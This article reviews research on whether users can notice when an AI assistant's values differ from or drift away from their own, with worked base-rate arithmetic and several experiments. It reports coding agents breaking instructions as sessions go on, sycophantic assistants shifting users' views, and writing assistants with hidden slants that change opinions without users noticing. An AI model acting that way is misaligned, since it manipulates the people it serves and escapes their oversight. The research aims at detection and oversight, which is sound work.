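# Whether users can detect when an AI system's values have drifted from their own

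## What it means for an AI system's values to differ from a user's, and what noticing it requires

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, value alignment is the problem of making a system's behaviour fit what people consider important, whether those people are a whole society or a single user. Alignment with a single user has become more pressing as AI systems answer letters, plan trips and take small decisions without asking first. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a digital assistant that handles a thesis supervisor's correspondence while she is away. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name and cites her rules. She would have granted this request, because she thinks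 an emergency this severe outweighs the rule.

The assistant got no fact wrong. It had her information and her precedents, and until then she may have had every reason to trust it. The problem was misalignment with a user, a difference between what the system's behaviour favours and what this particular user values. She may never learn of it, since she may not read the sent mail and a student who has just received a formal refusal may not argue. Delegation, letting a system choose or act in the user's place, is safe only to the extent that users notice such differences or somebody else notices for them.

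### Values, goals and preferences

Researchers use the word "value" loosely. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment in which 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. They take their own definitions from a survey of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes values, goals and preferences. Values, the most general, are guiding principles that hold across situations and that a person ranks against each other, such as consistency and care for students. Goals apply those values to a particular situation, here perhaps getting this student to a finished thesis on fair terms. Preferences rank the available options, such as an extension above a refusal.

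Only the lowest level leaves much of a record, and this is where the assistant went wrong. Past refusals are evidence of preferences, but they fit a supervisor who always puts the rule first and one who makes an exception when someone is in serious trouble equally well. If no earlier request came from a student in serious trouble, the precedents don't show which kind of supervisor this is.

For a user's purposes, an AI system's values are stable tendencies in its choices. Calling them values makes no claim about feelings or commitments behind them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure these tendencies in large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text to produce text that underlie current chatbots and AI agents. They ask a model many questions on one topic, have a second model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and average the results.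 The model's "value" on immigration, for example, is then a set of three probabilities, one for each stance.

Researchers disagree about how stable such tendencies are. Mazeika and colleagues compared the choices of 23 models across 500 described outcomes and argued that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, since the rankings held under rephrasing and translation into seven languages. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task the model was doing while it chose. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, they embedded the same kinds of question in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering between categories of outcome held, but rankings within a category changed considerably, and the exchange rates implied by the choices (how many lives in one region count as much as one life in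 another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

Other evidence against a fixed core is weaker or less direct. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that over half of the queries in a subjective task got inconsistent answers across five identical runs, but the task was predicting the emoji for a tweet, which is quite different from expressing a moral commitment. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several studies in which models' stated values diverge from those revealed by their choices. Together, these findings support describing a system's values only in relation to a particular sort of task. For example, a supervisor whose AI assistant has drafted committee papers for a year still knows little about how it will treat a student in distress.

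### Fixed mismatch and drift

An AI assistant may have ranked rules above compassion from the first day, while its user ranks compassion higher. A good test at the start could in principle expose this fixed mismatch. Value drift is misalignment with a user that arises or grows over time, because the system changes, the user changes, or both. Drift is harder for the user to detect, because a year of good service is evidence about the system as it was, and the trust it builds leads her to stop checking.

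Further training is one way a system's values can drift. Bhatia and colleagues sampled open models' answers to 550 questions during the stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Values changed early and substantially in the first stage, where a model learns to imitate example responses. One small Llama model, trained on real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration within the first 9% of training steps. The same model trained on a different data set barely changed in neutrality and became more supportive instead. The later stage, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers, usually had little effect, although one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. The study looked at models still being developed, not updates to a finished product. In both cases, though,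 an ordinary choice of training data, made for other reasons, can change a system's stances, and a user would see at most a new version name.

A system can also shift without retraining, as text accumulates in a long conversation or a stored memory. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model over moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7% of cases. After it researched political topics on the web, the figure was 1.7%, which suggests that repeating the questions does not by itself change its answers much. But in the research condition its actions, measured by which tool it picked for a task, changed in 9.9% of cases. A user who checked by asking the model for its positions would have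 missed most of those changes in action.

Drift appears smaller in simulated societies. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with set value profiles and converse. By a strict criterion, only 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o drifted, and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. However, drift was measured from each persona's position in its first two conversations, so any movement within those two would not count, and Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs shift early. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), programming agents broke their instructions more often as a session went on, particularly when comments in the code repeatedly argued for doing so. They did so most readily when the instruction went against something the model already favoured, such as security or privacy. These experiments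 show that systems drift, but they did not test whether a person would notice.

Finally, a system's values can come to differ from a user's because the user changes. McKinlay and colleagues describe someone who gets the entertainment they want from social media but later decides to protect their mental health and click less. The recommender has not changed, but it is now misaligned with this user, who at least knows that they have changed.

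A difference in values is harder to notice when the system has changed the user's own values. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. People phrase questions according to what they already believe, and the system adapts to them and tends to agree (sycophancy). Their questions narrow, and their confidence rises without any new information. This is a conceptual framework, not an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a value that might shift. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They have the facts right, but while discussing the decision with an assistant, they come under pressure, without realizing it, to hold that economic needs should override environmental protection.

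To notice misalignment, a user has to compare the system's behaviour with their own values, and in this case those values have changed. Suppose a person gives the environment a weight of 8 on a ten-point scale and the assistant's choices imply a weight of 4, a gap of 4. Some months later the person has dropped to 5, while the assistant's choices still imply 4. The gap is now 1, so it seems to the user that the assistant has got better at understanding them. Something has gone wrong only relative to the values they started with, or those they would endorse on reflection.

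A user's judgement may also change without anything having gone wrong. People change their minds for good reasons, sometimes in conversation, and a new view reached through a sound argument is not damage. Sharma and colleagues use authenticity as the test, meaning whether a judgement is true to the person's own values. That is hard to check from outside, and in their analysis of conversations they mostly rate the potential for distortion, since the transcripts seldom show what users value. A dated note of what the user thought beforehand could show that a change took place, but not whether it was for the better.

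### Hits, false alarms and base rates

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three preconditions for spotting a problem in a system's behaviour. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The supervisor might never see the email, might miss it in a log of eighty actions, or might read it and mistake it for a sensible application of her rule.

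Psychologists analyse tasks of this kind with signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of real mismatches that a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person wrongly reports as mismatches. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI because it separates sensitivity from response bias, which a raw success rate combines. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell bad cases from good ones, and response bias is how readily they raise an alarm given the same evidence. A very suspicious user can therefore have a high hit rate despite low sensitivity.

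What an alarm is worth depends on a further number, the base rate, meaning how common the problem is to begin with. Suppose drift is present in 5% of cases, and a user catches 60% of those while raising a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift present | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Drift absent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

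Of the 125 alarms, 30 are right, which is 24%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*), where *b* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. A user who caught every case of real drift, with the same false alarm rate, would still be right in only about 34% of alarms. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% instead would raise the share to 39%.

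Telling people to be more suspicious also leads them to raise more false alarms. If the evidence in good and bad cases follows two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The user in the table has a *d′* of about 1.5 and a bias towards saying nothing. If she loses that bias but keeps the same sensitivity, so that her miss rate equals her false-alarm rate, her hit rate rises from 60% to about 78% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to about 22%. Only 16% of her alarms are then correct. People will probably stop raising alarms if they find that five in six are false.

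### Why ordinary use is a weak test

Users mostly do not run tests. They use the system and take the absence of trouble as a good sign. If a system departs from a user's values in 1% of interactions, independently each time, the probability of encountering no departure in 100 interactions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A user needs about 300 interactions for a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

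A user who encounters a departure may also fail to notice it. With the 60% hit rate from above, the chance of having noticed none after 100 interactions rises to about 55%. Over the same 100 interactions, a user with a 10% false alarm rate would have objected to about ten good choices.

If anything, assuming that departures occur independently overstates the user's chance of noticing them. Departures probably cluster in particular kinds of situation, as Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest, and a user who never meets those situations may see no sign of them for years. Some departures exist only as a pattern across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives group fairness as an example of something overseers have to monitor across many decisions. An assistant that turned down students with clumsy English slightly more often than others might give a defensible reason every time. The supervisor,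 who gets only a dozen such emails a year, would have too few to see the pattern.

### Judging values is not like judging accuracy

Questions of value often have no agreed answer against which to check a system's output. When a program reports a haemorrhage on a head scan, later evidence can usually settle whether it was right, so radiologists can learn how accurate the program is and how well they catch its errors. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory applies straightforwardly to inaccurate outputs, but that for unfair ones someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which reports of unfairness are correct. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise the problem for European law. They imagine a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and defines fairness by its own minimum selection rates for minority groups,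 and they ask whether the customer's overseer is bound by that definition. They add that the standard itself may drift, which makes it hard to prove that an overseer went wrong.

When the values in question are a single user's, she seems able to judge whether the assistant has departed from them. The supervisor would have known the refusal was wrong as soon as she read it. This advantage is real and is greatest in concrete cases, since McKinlay and colleagues report from the literature that people struggle to state their values except through examples. The advantage shrinks when the user has no settled view, when the case sets two of her values against each other, or when she is using the assistant's reasons to make up her mind.

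The other difference is feedback. A user given a wrong train time finds out on the platform, whereas a refused extension may come to light months later or never. If the student drops out, nothing links that to an email sent in August. Without feedback, users cannot learn what share of such cases they catch.

### Perceived alignment, calibration and over-reliance

Users have no access to a system's internal objectives, so they judge its values by the behaviour they happen to observe. Their judgement is called perceived value alignment, the degree to which a user believes the system acts on the user's values, whether or not it does. Hegemann and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They warn that a system trained to raise its score on the scale may learn only to appear understanding. Perceived alignment can also be lower than actual alignment,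 as when a system acts just as the user would wish but explains itself so badly that she does not believe that it does.

Trust is also distinct from agreement in values, because a user can trust a system to be competent and still think it pursues the wrong outcome. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how much the system deserves it. If an assistant chooses as its user would in 95 cases out of 100, a user who expects 95 is well calibrated. If the assistant drifts to 80 and she still expects 95, she trusts it too much. Even a well-calibrated user, who rightly expects five choices in a hundred to differ from her own, may be unable to identify any of them.

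Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or choice when one's own judgement or a check would have served better. Laux and Ruschemeier use the older term automation bias for the human tendency to do this. Accepting a 1% error is not over-reliance if checking would be more burdensome than the error, so the stakes matter as well as the error rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how researchers measure reliance where an answer key exists. They take cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation and count how often the person switched to that recommendation when it was right and when it was wrong. (A "hit" in that work means accepting correct advice, so its hit rates are not comparable with those above.) To do the same for values, a researcher has to know in advance which recommendations were wrong for that person.

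## Experiments that ask people to predict what an AI would choose for them

A user who hands over a decision and never reads the result is relying on a prediction of what the system will choose. Researchers can measure how accurate these predictions are by paying people for correct ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) did this for economic decisions that have no one right answer for everybody, such as how much to give a stranger. Participants predicted one model's choices at one time, so the study provides evidence about a fixed mismatch, not drift.

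### The experiment

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant first made nine choices that affected their pay, in tokens worth a tenth of a US cent. In two gambles, they decided how much of 100 tokens to stake on a 35% chance of tripling the stake, and how much of 200 tokens to stake on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. For one choice, which measured patience, they stated how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four "dictator games", they decided how many tokens to give to a stranger who had no say. The stranger usually received one token for each token given, but received two in one version and half a token in another.

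The remaining two problems were strategic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a guessing game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on behalf of a human user in the same nine problems, plus a new one. They read the chatbot's instructions, which described a busy user who might earn tokens from the answer, but not the user's tastes. A prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know which model it was. It had to answer with only a number, without reasoning first, and He and colleagues averaged its answers, weighting each by its probability.

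These are the average results, with the last two columns explained below:

| Problem | People's choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake out of 100 | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Stake out of 200 | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
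| Gift out of 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
| Gift out of 300 | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| Gift out of 100, doubled | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| Gift out of 100, halved | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Cooperation in the dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Guessing game | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

### Expecting the AI to choose like the average person

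Relative prediction accuracy measures whether the average prediction is closer to the AI's choice or to people's own. If *P* is the mean prediction, *Y* the AI's mean choice and *X* the mean human choice, the formula is

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

An accuracy score of 1 means the average prediction equals the AI's choice, 0 means it equals the human average, and 0.5 means it is halfway between them. In the 100-token dictator game, people gave an average of 27.27 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68, while GPT-4o gave 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens below GPT-4o's choice and the human average was 21.67 below it, so the accuracy score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or about 0.20.

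Across the nine problems, accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and every 95% confidence interval lay below 0.5. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people expect an AI to choose more like the average person than it does. Accuracy fell slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.17, when the researchers excluded the 11% of participants who had copied text from the page, some of whom may have put the questions to a chatbot.

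Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a prediction differs from the human average in the right direction. In the 100-token gamble, people staked an average of 31.99 tokens and GPT-4o staked only 11.77, so anyone who anticipated the difference would have predicted less than 31.99. The mean prediction was 36.48, yet the accuracy score is 0.15, about the same as in problems where people got the direction right. A signed version, (*P* − *X*)/(*Y* − *X*), gives the same 0.20 for the dictator game but −0.22 for this gamble. The error is probably not due to chance, because the mean prediction is about 2.8 standard errors from the human average, based on the published spreads and correlation.

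In the other eight problems, the mean prediction moved from the human average towards GPT-4o's choice, but participants may not have known anything about GPT-4o. People who are unsure of an answer often choose one near the middle of the scale, which would be enough to produce these results. In all eight problems, the middle of the scale was on the same side of the human average as GPT-4o's choice. The two were on opposite sides only in the 100-token gamble, where the mean prediction moved towards the middle.

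Guessing near the middle cannot explain the predictions in the 100-token dictator game. Participants predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68 tokens, close to what people gave, although the middle guess of 50 would have been almost exactly right. The guessing game is weaker evidence of projection because the human average of 50.65 was almost the middle, so projecting and guessing near the middle would produce the same answer.

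Some evidence also suggests that people expect an AI to be more strategic than a person. In a guessing game of this kind, players all choose zero if everyone reasons it through and expects the others to do the same. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who chose zero against LLMs did so because they expected the LLMs to choose zero too. Six of them cited the models' ability to reason, and four expected cooperation. This is a very small group, selected for making an unusual choice, and they were playing against the AI. Participants in He and colleagues' study instead predicted how an AI would play for a user against other humans, and on average they expected it to guess about as people do.

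How badly people misjudge "AI" also depends on the model. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same problems, and in the 100-token dictator game the models gave away about 31, 89 and 0 tokens respectively. The mean prediction of 31.68 was very accurate for GPT-4o-mini, with a score of 0.94. Across the three models and nine problems, scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, but only five of the 27 were above 0.5. Participants who did not know which model they were predicting could not have been right about all four models, but many people who use an AI assistant could not name its model either.

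### Expecting the AI to choose like oneself

The averages hide large differences between participants. He and colleagues tested whether these followed the participants' own choices, which would indicate self-projection, the tendency to expect an AI's choices to resemble one's own more than they do. For each problem they fitted the line

*P*ᵢ = *α* + *ρX*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is one participant's prediction, *X*ᵢ is that participant's own choice measured from the group average, and *ε*ᵢ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The coefficient *ρ* is the amount by which the prediction rises for each unit of the participant's own choice. GPT-4o's average choice was the same for everybody, so if all participants had predicted it accurately, *ρ* would have been zero.

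The coefficient relating participants' own choices to their predictions of the chatbot's choices was above zero in all nine problems, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In the 100-token dictator game it was 0.35, so someone who gave ten tokens more than another participant predicted that the chatbot would give about three and a half tokens more. The coefficient was lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, where participants who cooperated predicted a rate of cooperation about 15 percentage points higher than those who defected.

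Participants' own choices explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions, so other factors caused much of the disagreement among them. It can also be reasonable for people to predict that an AI would choose as they do. Someone who believes that chatbots imitate people, and has no other evidence, can treat their own choice as a sample of one, though the prediction may still be wrong.

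In the 100-token dictator game, users whose choices differed most from GPT-4o's underestimated the difference, while those whose choices closely matched it overestimated the difference. GPT-4o gives 49 tokens. On the fitted line, someone who gives nothing predicts on average that GPT-4o will give about 22, so they expect a gap of about 22 when the true gap is 49. Someone who gives 50 predicts about 40, so they expect a gap of about 10 when there is almost none.

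Participants might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. To test this, He and colleagues also asked them to predict the AI's choice in a 200-token dictator game that they had not played themselves. Participants' gifts in the other dictator games explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, whereas their stakes in the two gambles explained 4% and 1%. This suggests that participants projected something like their own generosity. The test rules out copying an answer, but it does not completely rule out anchoring on an earlier number, because someone who remembered giving 30 tokens out of 100 could have doubled it.

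The simple regression probably underestimates self-projection. People make careless choices, so their choices are a noisy measure of their preferences, and that noise flattens the fitted line. When He and colleagues corrected for this by using choices in related problems, the coefficients for the gambles and dictator games rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

They also tested whether the two kinds of projection are the same. If people predicted the AI's choice by blending their own choice with the AI's true choice, giving their own a weight of *φ*, the self-projection coefficient would be *φ* and the relative prediction accuracy would be 1 − *φ*. The two would then add up to 1. The actual sums ranged from 0.28 to 0.60, with every confidence interval below 1. People seem to blend their own choice with what they think the average person would choose, and take little account of how the AI differs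 from that average.

Self-projection also occurs when people predict other people's choices. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people. The ratio of the coefficient for AI to the coefficient for people ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 and averaged 0.87, so participants projected onto the chatbot about as much as onto each other. But they predicted people much more accurately. In the 100-token dictator game, they expected an average gift of 23.93 tokens when the true average was 20.13, an error of less than four tokens, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. Self-projection largely cancels out in these averages because generous participants guess too high and stingy ones too low, so the larger error for GPT-4o comes mainly from its distance from the average person. The comparison is somewhat rough because the two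 groups took part eight months apart and the later one was seven years older on average.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found no significant evidence that people project their own preferences onto each other. Its 73 participants alternated between choosing and predicting others' choices. None of the eight measured preferences correlated significantly between the two roles, and the largest correlation was 0.20. A sample that small could miss a weak effect, but probably not one as strong as He and colleagues found between people. Participants in this study were learning other people's values, whereas He and colleagues gave theirs no examples of the AI's choices to learn from, which may account for some of the difference.

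Experience with AI barely reduced projection. Participants who used AI at least two days a week had a coefficient only 0.06 lower than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest reduction within the 95% confidence interval was 0.16, compared with a typical coefficient of about 0.4. Paying for a subscription made no difference, and people who had used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. Experienced users' predictions were also no more accurate. Most of their experience probably came from tasks unlike dividing money with a stranger.

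### Beliefs about what an AI can do

People also have to judge whether an AI can do a task, and there is more evidence about how they learn this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Later studies examined how people generalise from one task to another.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to study how people predict ChatGPT's performance. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Participants expected it to do worse on problems people found harder. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of another person's chance of success by about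 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2, although the right adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

Feedback did not entirely correct this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or the AI and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). Yet 34% of the participants who saw an AI with a name and a human manner ended up assigning both kinds to it, compared with 15% of those who saw the same system presented as an impersonal black box. More of the black-box group also chose the best division of work (73% against 55%). The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the results are still evidence that a human-like presentation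 makes it harder to learn what an AI does well.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed parents mistakes made by a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but much less strange, because a person might misread the question that way. The 454 participants who saw strange mistakes lost considerably more trust than the 451 who saw equally useless but understandable ones, and fewer chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%). If people judge values in the same way, they may forgive a bad choice, such as the refusal to the thesis student, because a sensible person might have made it. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test how people judge values.

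Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from an LLM's answer to one question to its performance on another, across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's estimates, and trained a program to predict when a pair would do so.

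They then used these predicted beliefs to score eight LLMs on how well their results matched what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest. When the stakes were so high that a user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 scored lowest, because its good answers led people to expect success where it failed. The high-stakes differences were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model) and depend on simulated beliefs, but they show how a more capable model can be harder to predict where errors matter most.

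One example in the study is closely related to values. Llama-2, an LLM from Meta, correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. Seeing this made people more confident that it could tell which of two short stories, one about a stabbing and one about a parent taking away a child's games, described a clear wrong, but it chose incorrectly. People may therefore overestimate how well an assistant can apply an ethical principle when it can explain the principle well.

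A gift of 49 tokens is close to what one user would choose and far from what another would, whereas a wrong sum is wrong for every user. One user's good experience with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it will suit another. For the same reason, the mathematics experiments can suggest why people mispredict an AI's choices, but not how often people misjudge how well an AI fits their own values.

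### What happens with newer and more personal assistants

GPT-4o is now an old model, and there appears to be no published replication of He and colleagues' experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The accuracy scores are unlikely to stay the same, given how much four models differed in January 2025. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think self-projection is more likely to persist because it does not depend on what the model chooses. As long as everyone gets the same response, many people who predict it from their own preferences will be wrong.

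Personalisation changes this, because an assistant that learns from its user's past gifts should give more when that user is more generous. A coefficient of 0.35 might then be too high, too low or exactly right. To find out which, an experimenter would have to compare it with how strongly the assistant's actual choices follow the user's. People could still project preferences onto the assistant that it has not picked up, but He and colleagues did not test this.

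People who help build a personal agent can still misjudge how well it represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to create agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 drafted a description of each person from a survey, and the participant corrected and tested it in an interview. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well. But when participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents were more alike and more decisive than the people. Fell argues that taking part can produce too much trust. The study cannot establish this because it had only 12 participants and no comparison group, and some of the mismatches may have occurred because people had no settled views on energy.

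A better test of personal fit would start from each participant's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this with eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisors built from the participant's own value profile. One advisor matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, another matches only the decision, and the third matches only the reasons. Participants choose which advisor they would rather ask, and then which they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them in new situations. This measures whether people prefer the better match, but someone can prefer one advisor without being able to say where another differs from them.

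He and colleagues' use of averages also limits what the experiment can show about a single user. A participant who predicted 31 tokens was wrong about GPT-4o's average gift, but a user who gives 50 would have been happy with its choice. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know about occasional bad choices as well as the average one, but participants did not have to predict the bad ones.

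The participants also never saw what GPT-4o had chosen, so the experiment produced no hits or false alarms. Someone who expects a gift of 22 tokens and then reads that the assistant gave away 49 may well object, and the mistaken prediction could make the difference more obvious. But if they expect a small difference, they have less reason to read the record, and He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that such errors can lead people to delegate too much.

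## Experiments with assistants whose slant users were not told about

The participants in He and colleagues' experiment predicted choices that they never saw. People who write with an AI assistant see each suggestion and can reject it before it enters the text, so a slant should be easier to notice. Researchers have tested this by giving people an assistant with a hidden slant and asking them afterwards what they thought of it. The slant stays the same throughout, so these experiments are mostly evidence about a fixed mismatch, but in several of them the users' own opinions changed.

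### An assistant that argued for one side

The design goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 1,506 people in the United States reply to a post asking whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word.

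The researchers gave 508 participants a model with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and 491 a model with a hidden instruction to explain why it is bad. With only one instruction at the start, the model drifted towards the participant's side if the participant argued firmly for it, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that, with both instructions, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended view.

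Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side. Haste explains some of this. Those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's view, but those who took four to six minutes moved about half as far. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The assistant that was critical of social media moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

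Jakesch and colleagues then asked the assisted participants whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced", and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument:

| | Shared the assistant's view | Held the opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had influenced them | 34% | about 20% |

More than half of the opponents agreed that the suggestions were balanced. Only 15% of them said that the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

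The answers about influence are hard to interpret because a participant who denied any influence was wrong only if the assistant had changed that participant's argument, and a group average can't show whose arguments changed. The ten-point difference in the survey could mean that one person in ten switched sides and nobody else moved, or that most people moved slightly. In the first case, 20% is not too low. The effect on the writing was larger, which makes widespread unawareness more likely, but the researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, so they couldn't check any individual's answer. The difference between 34% and 20% may also be accurate, since people who shared the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions.

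### Whether opponents notice more often

Users who opposed the slant reported it three times as often as users who shared it. The opponents' rate is the relevant one for detecting misalignment with a user. An assistant that always argues a user's side is biased, but it is misaligned with that user on the issue only if the user wants to hear both sides or holds the view less strongly than the assistant expresses it. The 10% figure therefore mostly measures how often people notice a bias in their favour.

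It is less clear that opponents are better at telling a slanted assistant from a fair one, since people may call a text unbalanced because they disagree with it. Testing this would require measuring how often people wrongly call an even-handed assistant slanted. Jakesch and colleagues had no group that used an even-handed assistant, and their unaided writers had no assistant to rate.

If 20% of opponents and 5% of those who shared the view would have called even a fair assistant unbalanced, sensitivity (*d′*) would be 0.32 for opponents and 0.36 for the others. The two groups would then be about equally good at detecting a slant, and opponents would only be more willing to call an assistant unbalanced. These false alarm rates are invented, but the experiment doesn't rule them out.

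A smaller problem is how participants were sorted into the two groups. Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had believed before the discussion only after it ended, when the assistant had already shifted those recollections slightly, by 14% of a standard deviation. Opponents who were persuaded without noticing might remember having agreed all along. They would then count as people who shared the view, which would raise the share of noticers among the remaining opponents.

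The question is also a rough measure of detection because "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, and someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided might well agree. Autocomplete is also supposed to continue what the user has begun. If a participant has just typed that social media spreads lies, a second sentence against social media looks like the tool working as intended. A better test would give some participants an even-handed assistant, record everyone's opinion beforehand, and ask which way the suggestions leaned.

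### Why warnings did not help

Several of the same researchers later covered more topics and tested whether a warning would protect people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

In the first experiment, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant, and a third group had no help at all. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people with no help, which is almost a quarter of the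 distance from "not sure" (3) to "yes" (5). The list had a weaker effect, so the assistant did more than supply new arguments.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Users put themselves in this group by refusing suggestions, so comparing it with the unaided group is risky. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant's position accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the users who accepted none probably leaned against that position from the start, which would tend to hide a shift towards it.

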